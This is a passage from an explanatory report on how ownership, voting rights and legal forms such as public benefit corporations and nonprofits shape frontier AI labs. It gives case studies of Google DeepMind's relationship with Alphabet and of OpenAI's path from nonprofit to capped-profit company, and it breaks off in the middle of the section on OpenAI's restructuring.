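# How Ownership and Corporate Structure Shape Frontier AI Labs

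## How ownership gives power over a research lab

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best-known labs have quite different owners. Google DeepMind belongs to a publicly listed company, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of an investment fund. All of them need compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models), money, researchers, and the freedom to set a research direction (what they study, publish and build, and how much safety work they do). An owner can grant or withhold each of these, some more easily than others.

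### What an owner can grant or withhold

Control over computing gives an owner the most direct power over a lab. A parent company with its own data centres decides how many chips go to the lab and how many to its other products. An outside shareholder can have similar power if it also sells cloud computing. This makes it a strategic investor, one that also supplies, buys from or competes with the lab. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), using evidence mostly from before October 2024. The labs received discounted computing and promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Amazon had announced $8 billion for Anthropic, and press reports said Anthropic had promised to spend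 at least $4 billion with Amazon in return for the first half of that sum. Some terms also made it harder for a lab to buy computing elsewhere. In late 2023, when developers reported waits of several months to rent AI chips, a lab that fell out with its supplier could not have counted on finding another.

Control over funding gives owners similar power, because so much of a lab's money goes on compute. In an April 2024 interview quoted by FTC staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A lab has to find that money before the model earns anything. A parent company controls the money through the lab's budget, and an outside investor does so by deciding whether to join the next funding round.

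Researchers are harder to control. An owner can pay them well, give them shares, merge their teams or close their projects, but it cannot stop them from resigning and taking much of what they know with them. Owners do have ways to acquire that knowledge before researchers leave. Under at least one of the partnerships in the FTC study, the two companies could exchange employees, and one company described these embedded staff as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

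Research direction mostly depends on the other three and on who can choose the chief executive. Contracts can also affect it. In at least one partnership, the lab had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as current as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. The FTC staff also found that investors had rights to consult with or advise a lab, but used them to varying degrees. Holding such a right is therefore weak evidence that an investor influences daily research.

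### Economic rights and control rights

An economic right is a claim on a company's profits or sale value. A control right is the power to elect directors or to approve or block decisions. Owning most of a company does not always mean running it, though it is easy to assume so because an ordinary share carries both kinds of right.

The law does not require voting power to match economic ownership. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. The company's charter (its founding document, also called the certificate of incorporation) can let one class elect particular directors and give some directors more votes than others. In the extreme case, a "golden share" confers control rights but no economic rights, as the law firm PierFerd notes in *Moelis and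 Its Aftermath*. Amazon and Google, by contrast, reportedly took non-voting shares in Anthropic.

In a hypothetical lab that separates profit rights from votes, an investor has a claim on 60% of the profits but no vote. The founder has 5% of the profits and 55% of the votes. Employees and small shareholders hold the remaining profit rights and votes. The lab has finished a new model, and its safety team asks for six more months of testing, which would cost the company $1 billion in profit.

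| Holder | Share of profits | Share of votes | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 60% | 0% | $600 million |
| Founder | 5% | 55% | $50 million |
| Employees and others | 35% | 45% | $350 million |

The board of directors, which runs the company, formally decides whether to delay for six months of safety testing. But under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the holders of a majority of votes can usually remove directors with or without cause, so the founder, who holds that majority, can replace a board that refuses the delay. The founder bears five cents of every dollar the delay costs. The investor bears twelve times as much and has no vote.

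The split of rights determines who decides and how much the decision costs them, but not what they want. The same founder could overrule the safety team to beat a rival, and an investor who feared a disaster would be just as powerless to stop the release. The table also leaves out people outside the company, who might bear most of the harm from an unsafe model.

The example also assumes that the lab can afford to wait. Suppose it spends $200 million a month more than it earns and has $600 million in the bank. A six-month delay would then require another $600 million, and if the investor is the only one willing to provide it, the investor can insist on the original release date as a condition. The founder has the same votes as before and still decides, but must choose between releasing the model and running out of cash. Labs that must keep raising money are more like this second version, so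 counting votes will often overstate how free their founders are.

Shareholders can also bargain for control directly. By default control follows votes, but Rauterberg observes in *The Separation of Voting and Control* that shareholders in private companies routinely alter their rights by contract. Delaware expanded what these contracts can do in July 2024, after a court struck down an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis broad vetoes. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out in *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) that an agreement can now let a shareholder appoint officers, veto mergers or compel dividends, which is more than most majority shareholders can do by voting.

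They worry that responsibility has not kept up with this power. Shareholders generally owe one another no duties, though controlling shareholders do in limited circumstances, as Pollman and Will (2025) explain in *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control*. Since March 2025, Delaware's statute on conflicts of interest has defined a controlling shareholder as someone who has a majority of the votes, the right to choose a majority of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority equivalent to majority control. The investor in the example meets none of these tests, even though it dictates the release date. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon would treat a shareholder with contractual control over a particular board decision as a controller for that decision. They would exclude ordinary vetoes, reasoning that a veto does not let a shareholder substitute its will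 for the board's. That distinction may be hard to maintain when a lab has only one source of compute, because a refusal can then have nearly the same effect as an order.

### Directors' duties and the main legal forms

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two that directors owe to the company and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision, even if it turns out badly, as long as most of the directors have no conflict of interest and act carefully and in good faith.

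In an ordinary corporation the directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its shareholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. A board could still delay a model because an accident would ruin the business, and the business judgment rule would very probably protect that decision. Directors have less discretion when they sell control of the company, because the Delaware Supreme Court's *Revlon* decision of 1986 then requires them to get the best value reasonably available for shareholders.

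A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning most or all of its shares. The parent chooses the board. If it owns all the shares, it has all the economic and control rights, and the lab's independence depends on contracts or on the parent's restraint.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware created the form in 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on stock markets or plan to soon. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of its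 objectives for that benefit and for the people it affects, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its progress, and an assessment of its success. The company doesn't have to publish this statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

A PBC's directors owe no duty to a member of the public just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance competing interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Listing greatly lowers this threshold for a company the size of a leading lab. If a PBC were worth $500 billion, its shareholders would need $10 billion of shares to sue while it was private and $2 million once it had listed.

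Even when a shareholder can sue, the legal test favors directors. A PBC director meets the duty to balance interests if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Delaware Court of Chancery first applied this test to the sale of control of a PBC on 29 July 2026, in a case about the student lender MPower Financing. Two existing investors provided financing that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued the directors who had approved it (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The judge dismissed the claims, holding that PBC directors do not have to pursue the best price alone because that would contradict their duty to balance. The judge did not decide whether courts should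 examine such sales more closely than other PBC decisions (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The case also did not test how the directors weighed the other interests, because the plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better financial offer.

The PBC form therefore permits a lab's board to put the public interest first but does little to require it. A PBC board that delays a model for the public's sake has stronger legal protection than an ordinary board. One that rushes the model out has nearly the same protection, provided it informed itself and had no conflict of interest. Anthropic, itself a PBC, made a similar point when it announced its trust, saying that the form allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) concludes that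 the statute's default rules weaken a company's commitment to its purpose unless its charter changes them.

A nonprofit may earn money, but it has no shareholders and cannot distribute profits to owners. If it is a charity, its directors must use its assets for its charitable purpose, a duty that a state attorney general can usually enforce. This structure protects the purpose better than a PBC charter does, but it makes raising billions of dollars much harder because there are no shares to sell. A nonprofit can still raise money from investors by controlling a for-profit company in which they hold economic rights, as OpenAI's nonprofit did. It cannot simply merge into a PBC, because Delaware forbids mergers between PBCs and nonprofit corporations that have no stock.

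A purpose trust holds property for a declared aim instead of for named people. Traditional common law recognised such a trust only if it was charitable, because otherwise a trust without beneficiaries had nobody to enforce it. Delaware's statute removes that obstacle. The version in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, in force since August 2025, relies on an "enforcer" appointed under the trust's terms or by a court. Someone with only a general public interest in the aim has no right under the statute to ask the court to appoint one. Facebook used a purpose trust in 2019 to set up independent oversight (Business Law Today, 2019). If such a trust holds shares that elect directors, it can have control rights over a lab without a financial stake in it, though the public still depends on the trustees and whoever can enforce the trust's terms.

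### The steps by which ownership changes

Lawyers have a fairly short list of ways to move economic and control rights from one set of hands to another.

- In an investment round the board issues new shares, which shrinks everyone else's percentage and may bring the newcomer votes or a board seat. Delaware lets buyers pay in property or "any benefit to the corporation" as well as cash, so a cloud company could in principle pay in computing.
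- A recapitalisation replaces existing claims on the company with new ones, for instance by exchanging one class of shares for another. It can shift control without bringing in any new money.
- A merger combines two companies into one, normally after both boards and the shareholders approve. Owners of the absorbed company receive cash or shares in the survivor.
- A spin-off turns a unit or team into a separate company. The former parent may keep a stake or give it up.
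- An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock market. Founders can keep control through shares with extra votes.
- A court or regulator can order a divestiture, the sale or separation of a business or shareholding. It can also block a deal or attach conditions to it.

### Telling whether ownership was the cause

Suppose a lab published 60 of every 100 finished projects before a takeover and 30 afterwards. If labs that kept the same owners went from 60 to 40 over the same period, then 20 points of the drop would probably have happened anyway, and the takeover accounts for about 10. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It compares the change at one lab with the change at others, and so allows for the possibility that the whole industry became more commercial at once. Amodei's figures point to a possible reason for such a shift, because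 when the cost of a model rises from $1 billion towards $10 billion, every lab needs customers or a rich owner, whatever its legal form.

The method assumes that the labs would have followed the same trend without a takeover, which is hard to check with so few frontier labs. Labs also react to one another. If one stops publishing, its rivals may stop too, and then they no longer show what would have happened without the takeover.

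Reverse causation is probably the worst difficulty. A lab that has already decided to build expensive products needs capital, and may change its ownership to get it. The new structure then coincides with the commercial turn but did not cause it. Dates help, since a shift in research that came well before anyone planned the deal cannot be an effect of the deal. Documents help more, because a contract term, a board vote or sworn testimony can show who had the power to decide, whether they used it, and who wanted something else. Without such records, a case can often show that an ownership right made an outcome possible, but much less often that the lab would have acted differently under another owner.

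## Google DeepMind, a lab owned by its parent company

Demis Hassabis and two co-founders set up DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, holds both the economic and control rights to the lab.

### The sale and the attempt to undo part of it

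The founders sold DeepMind on the condition that Google create an ethics board for the lab's technology, and Google reportedly also accepted limits on its military use. Such conditions offer little protection unless someone outside the owner's control can enforce them, and DeepMind would not say who sat on the board. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's research and its uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Most of the reviewers would therefore be checking their own employer's use of the technology.

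On the same video call, Hassabis announced that the lab's attempt to negotiate more independence was over. The founders had argued that no single company should control the kind of powerful AI they hoped to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use.

A partial spin-off would not by itself have made DeepMind independent. If Alphabet had kept 80% of the ordinary shares, it could still have chosen the whole board, unless the new company's charter reserved seats for other people or limited Alphabet's votes.

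The nonprofit structure would have given DeepMind more independence. Many British nonprofits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. The members normally choose the directors, so control of DeepMind would have depended on who the members were. Google could have kept paying for research in return for a licence to use it, but it would have had no shares giving it the power to replace the lab's leaders or move its staff onto a product.

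Google had a financial reason to refuse. It was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from the research, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. An independent board might have refused to work on Google's products while Google kept funding the lab. DeepMind had little bargaining power, because leaving would have meant finding another backer to cover its losses. The founders' argument may also have made agreement harder, because the more powerful they expected the technology to become, the stronger their case for taking it out of one company's control and the more Google stood to lose by agreeing.

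The failed talks are good evidence that ownership mattered, because the lab's leaders asked for a different structure and the owner refused. It is much harder to establish how an independent DeepMind would have used its freedom.

### From the Brain merger to the 2026 change of leadership

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, hoping to speed up progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). DeepMind's managers had directed projects from the top, while Brain's researchers mostly followed their own interests. Google already owned both groups, so it could combine them without issuing shares or asking an outside owner for consent. The merger probably also made DeepMind harder to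 sell later, since the lab now included people and projects that had never been part of the company Google bought.

Any limits on military use that Google accepted in 2014 did not keep the lab's models out of defence work. In 2018, after protests over a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of AI models, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

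Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes what followed. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the lab, resigned in June after months of unsuccessfully lobbying colleagues and managers. Some London staff started a union drive, the first formal one at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

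Independence would have given DeepMind's leaders the power to refuse the contract, but they might have signed it anyway. OpenAI and xAI, which have quite different owners, made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu's job includes developing the Gemini models and the products built on them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).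 News also broke that day that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to found a company in which Google would invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Hassabis wanted to concentrate on long-term strategy and science, including work at Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that came out of DeepMind. Pichai wrote that the two of them had long discussed such a role. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Nolan, saw the change as part of a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that much of its leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London.

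The announced facts fit either account. Alphabet owned the lab before and after the change, and a senior vice president can have a lot of freedom or very little, depending on what Pichai allows. The timing suggests that poor results played a part. Google had promised its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June, then missed that date and another in mid-July. One of the engineers told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance by reorganising and moving computing power around. If that happened here, the lab lost some independence because it had fallen behind, and the August change did not cause the earlier delays.

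### How Google divides its chips

Alphabet can now spend far more on computing than any buyer could have offered DeepMind in 2014. It spent $91.4 billion on capital investments in 2025, mostly servers and data centres, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). It first expected to spend $175–185 billion in 2026, but had raised that forecast to $195–205 billion by July and kept it there in October, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

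Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). That is about $560 million a day, so Alphabet spends DeepMind's original purchase price roughly every 28 hours. The lab gets only part of this, because the same budget pays for computing for Search, advertising and Google Cloud, which rents computing to outside customers. The spending is also becoming a strain. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left over after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, compared with plus $73.3 billion for all of 2025.

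On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said planning starts with the computing Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, because he considers those models the foundation for the rest of the business. Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. Pichai added that Cloud would have earned more if it had been able to meet demand, so the computing shortage also affected paying customers. At the end of March, Cloud had a backlog of $462 billion in signed contracts, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

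Alphabet's finance chief said that just over half of Google's machine-learning computing in 2026 will go to Cloud customers, according to Lokenauth's *Google Earning Report*. Google DeepMind shares the rest with Search and advertising, so the lab must get less than half of the total.

Within the lab, researchers compete for the computing that is left, according to former staff in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026). At Google Brain, each researcher used to receive credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and sometimes used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps some computing for individual projects, but supply is tight whenever it is training a large model. According to Andrew Dai, a former researcher at the lab, Google paused some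 research for about three months in 2024 because of one training run, and some people abandoned their projects.

This is compatible with Pichai's claim that the lab comes first. Suppose Google has 100 chips. It has promised 52 to Cloud customers, is using 30 to train the next Gemini, and has 18 left for everything else inside the company, including search features and exploratory research. If the training run needs ten more chips, they have to come from the 18, because the customers have contracts. The lab then has more computing overall, while the supply for everything else has fallen by more than half. These numbers are invented, except for Cloud's share, but they show how Gemini can get priority for Google's chips while a researcher with an unrelated idea gets almost none.

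Google said it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing the needs of customers and users against long-term research. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, argue that Google Cloud has already won the contest. They estimate that Google will sell Anthropic more than 20% of the tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips) it ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027. Anthropic, which competes directly with Google DeepMind and is partly owned by Google, rents hundreds of thousands more.

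The analysts think Google made this choice for money. They estimate that Gemini's annualised revenue was $12 billion in mid-2026, and they expect outside sales of AI computing and TPUs to approach $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. These are forecasts, but they suggest a conflict of interest. A lab with its own shareholders would have no reason to want its best chips in a rival's data centre, whereas Alphabet earns money whether Gemini or a rival uses them.

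### From games to Gemini

At first, Google funded DeepMind research with little immediate commercial use. Hassabis told Stanford GSB (2026) that games were the "perfect proving ground" for DeepMind's early ideas. In 2016 its AlphaGo system defeated a world champion at Go, a board game that had long been a challenge for AI (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*). A later system, AlphaZero, learned several games by playing against itself on 5,000 TPUs, according to Scientific American. DeepMind also built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A start-up with heavy losses would have struggled to pay for years of such research.

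Since ChatGPT's release, Google DeepMind has given priority to Gemini. Dai wanted to improve how AI models understand images after Gemini failed to work out who was winning a board game from photographs. He concluded that he could not get enough computing power for the project inside Google, so he left to found a start-up. He said researchers who want more chips now tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said some people at the top labs are more interested in other things but work on language models because they would otherwise have no chips. Both men now work at start-ups, so they may be more critical than colleagues who stayed.

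Ownership alone cannot explain this shift, because Google also owned the lab when it focused on games. The threat to Google's main business came later. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no search company as a parent, also put most of their effort into language models and then into coding. This suggests that much of the shift would have happened under another owner.

The parent's influence is easier to see in how the company chose between commercial projects. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals got ahead in coding and in agents that carry out long tasks. Google accepted that it needed to improve in both areas. A lab with no search engine to protect might have moved sooner, but the evidence for this is largely one anonymous account.

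Kan and colleagues make a similar claim about an earlier decision. They write that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google feared damage to its core business. Hassabis, who leads the lab, may have been just as cautious. Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis said in an interview a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". An independent DeepMind under Hassabis might well have held the chatbot back too.

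The lab now publishes a lot about its products' risks. For Gemini 4 Argon, its flagship model of autumn 2026, it released a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. The commentator Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the report's length but often could not tell what its scores meant. The model card describes the training data and methods only in general terms. Outsiders can use such documents to judge whether a model is dangerous, but not to learn how to build it, as they could with a full research paper.

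### Why researchers leave

Many researchers left Google DeepMind in 2026. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. The reasons staff gave Nolan for the departures included large offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in labs about to go public. One engineer, who had long been working 60-hour weeks, said people were burning out. Google replied that talent regularly moves between technology companies.

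Ownership most directly affects researchers' hopes of getting rich. If a researcher holds $1 million of shares in an independent lab and the lab's value triples, the shares become worth $3 million. If the same lab were a tenth of a larger company whose other businesses stayed flat, tripling its value would raise the whole company's value by 20%, and $1 million of shares in the parent would become $1.2 million. The parent can make up the difference with bonuses, and Google offered some staff large retention and equity awards. But the parent has to pay for these itself, whereas if an independent lab went public, the investors buying its shares would fund the researcher's gain.

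A shortage of computing power is another reason researchers leave. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that Google's cloud business is booming by renting out chips that its own researchers say they cannot get enough of, and that this is helping to push them out. Anna Goldie, a former DeepMind researcher, said that Google offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway and co-founded a start-up, which raised $335 million and, by her account, has about as much computing power as Google had offered her. She said that she and her co-founder can now decide how to use it without asking "10 layers above me for permission".

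### The case for integration

Pichai argues that owning both the models and the chips helps Google stay ahead, since its engineers can design each to suit the other. Alphabet's other businesses protect DeepMind's funding in a bad year, but they also mean that Alphabet has less need for the lab to lead. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic need leading models to survive, whereas Google could do very well in AI without being at the frontier.

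The lab's recovery in autumn 2026 supports the case for integration. On 30 September Google announced Argon and said it would never release the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Argon beat OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus on several benchmarks, but trailed on two of the four coding tests Google published. Mathur (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that by late November Gemini 4 models were competing with rivals at the top of industry benchmarks. In August Kan and colleagues had put DeepMind's chance of reaching the frontier again at practically zero, a forecast that now looks badly wrong. The new management deserves only part of the credit, since Google had said it was already training Gemini 4 before Kavukcuoglu took over.

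Google DeepMind said in Argon's October safety report that Gemini models had improved by 0.118 points a month since April 2026 on an internal index of 92 tests, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon itself scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to greater investment and more computing power, not to AI speeding up its own development. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the report's figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of changes and remained essential for choosing research directions and designing experiments.

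In a November interview, Kavukcuoglu gave AI more of the credit, saying that models that help build their successors were driving the recent gains. The interview also covered several newer models, so the two accounts do not strictly conflict. The October report is better evidence about Argon because it gives measurements.

If the report is right, Argon improved largely because of things a rich parent company can provide, but a lab can get them without being owned. Anthropic uses Google's chips as a customer, and its contracts may protect it better than an internal promise protects a team at DeepMind. Dai similarly said that start-ups can count on getting the computing they have paid for. An independent DeepMind could have signed a contract like Anthropic's, but it would have had to fund it with money from investors or customers instead of profits from Google Search.

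## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with its lab in California. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Their stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares, so nobody could buy OpenAI the way Google had bought DeepMind the year before. But OpenAI also had no profitable business like Google Search to fund it, and within two years its founders had decided that donations would not be enough.

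### Why a nonprofit went looking for investors

*OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In emails published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), the founders explained why they needed much more.

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that the economics of AI research had changed. Google used to run many experiments at once on its big computing cluster, which was not a great advantage, so university labs could still compete. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and Sutskever thought this meant labs needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete. A month later he wrote that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most labs use to train AI) and guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000.

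He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Donors could cover that. But he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and his only limit on the total was that less than $10 billion of hardware would ultimately be enough to build AGI. Ten billion dollars is more than 70 times what the nonprofit has ever raised in donations.

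Brockman had evidence that the nonprofit form was limiting how much OpenAI could raise. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that his fundraising conversations with people who took AGI seriously had shown "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments". He also said OpenAI was losing recruits to rivals almost entirely over pay, a problem that shares could help with.

OpenAI was not about to run out of money, though. In private notes from November 2017, quoted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that the lab needed no more than $150 million for 2018 and that, for the moment, more money would not make it move faster. In December 2018 Altman wrote that OpenAI had enough for about two years even with aggressive growth. The founders were therefore seeking money for the lab they planned to build, and their research plans changed before their legal structure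 did. This kind of reverse causation makes the effects of ownership hard to study. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting Musk in court, but Musk also expected the work to be expensive, writing in December 2018, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

The founders agreed about the money but disagreed about who should control the company. In September 2017 Musk wanted 50–60% of the equity in a new for-profit company, to be its chief executive, and to appoint four directors, compared with three for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He expected the board to grow and his share of it to fall to a quarter. Brockman and Sutskever replied that his terms could still leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, and the talks collapsed.

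He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. By OpenAI's account, this would have immediately brought a budget of $1 billion. It would also have made OpenAI a lab inside a listed company, as DeepMind was. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to making a related purchase through Tesla because Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

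### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership that investors and employees could partly own but that the nonprofit controlled. To reconcile private ownership with nonprofit control, OpenAI limited how much each investor could earn and called the partnership a "capped-profit" company. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

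TechCrunch worked through the example of a $10 million investment. The cap takes effect once the stake has returned 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If the stake earns $400 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it earns $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion.

The cap does not affect an investor's first $1 billion, so until then the investor has the same reason to want higher profits as a shareholder in any other start-up. It set out how to divide an enormous fortune, but did little to reduce commercial pressure before OpenAI had made one. The cap was also not fixed. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected later ones to be lower. But *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online post that collects what is known about the terms, cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a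 $1 billion limit would double in about four years and pass $6 billion in ten.

The control rights were stricter. Investors and employees had to sign a statement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published principles, came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to a 2022 message to Musk that OpenAI later published, the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

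When OpenAI announced the partnership, it employed about 100 people and said it was focusing exclusively on new AI technology, "not commercial products". It released ChatGPT less than four years later. Investors who expected a return probably encouraged the move to commercial products, but OpenAI also needed money for its research, a cost the founders had forecast before they had any investors.

### The five days in November 2023

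On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and neither investors nor staff had a vote. But Altman returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

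If the board had refused to give in, it would have kept all its votes, but it could not have made researchers stay or investors put in more money. It risked controlling a company that had lost both the money for chips and many of the people who knew how to build its models. The 2019 structure may have made this worse, because the equity OpenAI used to attract employees also gave them a financial reason to oppose anything that threatened the company's value.

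An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led to Altman's dismissal, so the episode doesn't show how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous model. Employees who sided with Altman in a dispute about candour might have sided with the directors if they had seen alarming test results. The board would still have needed to persuade them, because its formal powers alone were not enough.

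Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair of the new board. In the following months Sutskever and Jan Leike, another leading researcher, left OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reports that departing researchers warned that the company was putting growth ahead of safety.

### Two plans for a new structure

By October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and it wanted a structure closer to an ordinary company's. Its December 2024 plan would have turned the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit no longer controlled. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with its own charitable projects in health care, education and science.

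Because OpenAI was a charity, it needed outside consent to restructure, unlike Google when it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Both opened reviews, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances.

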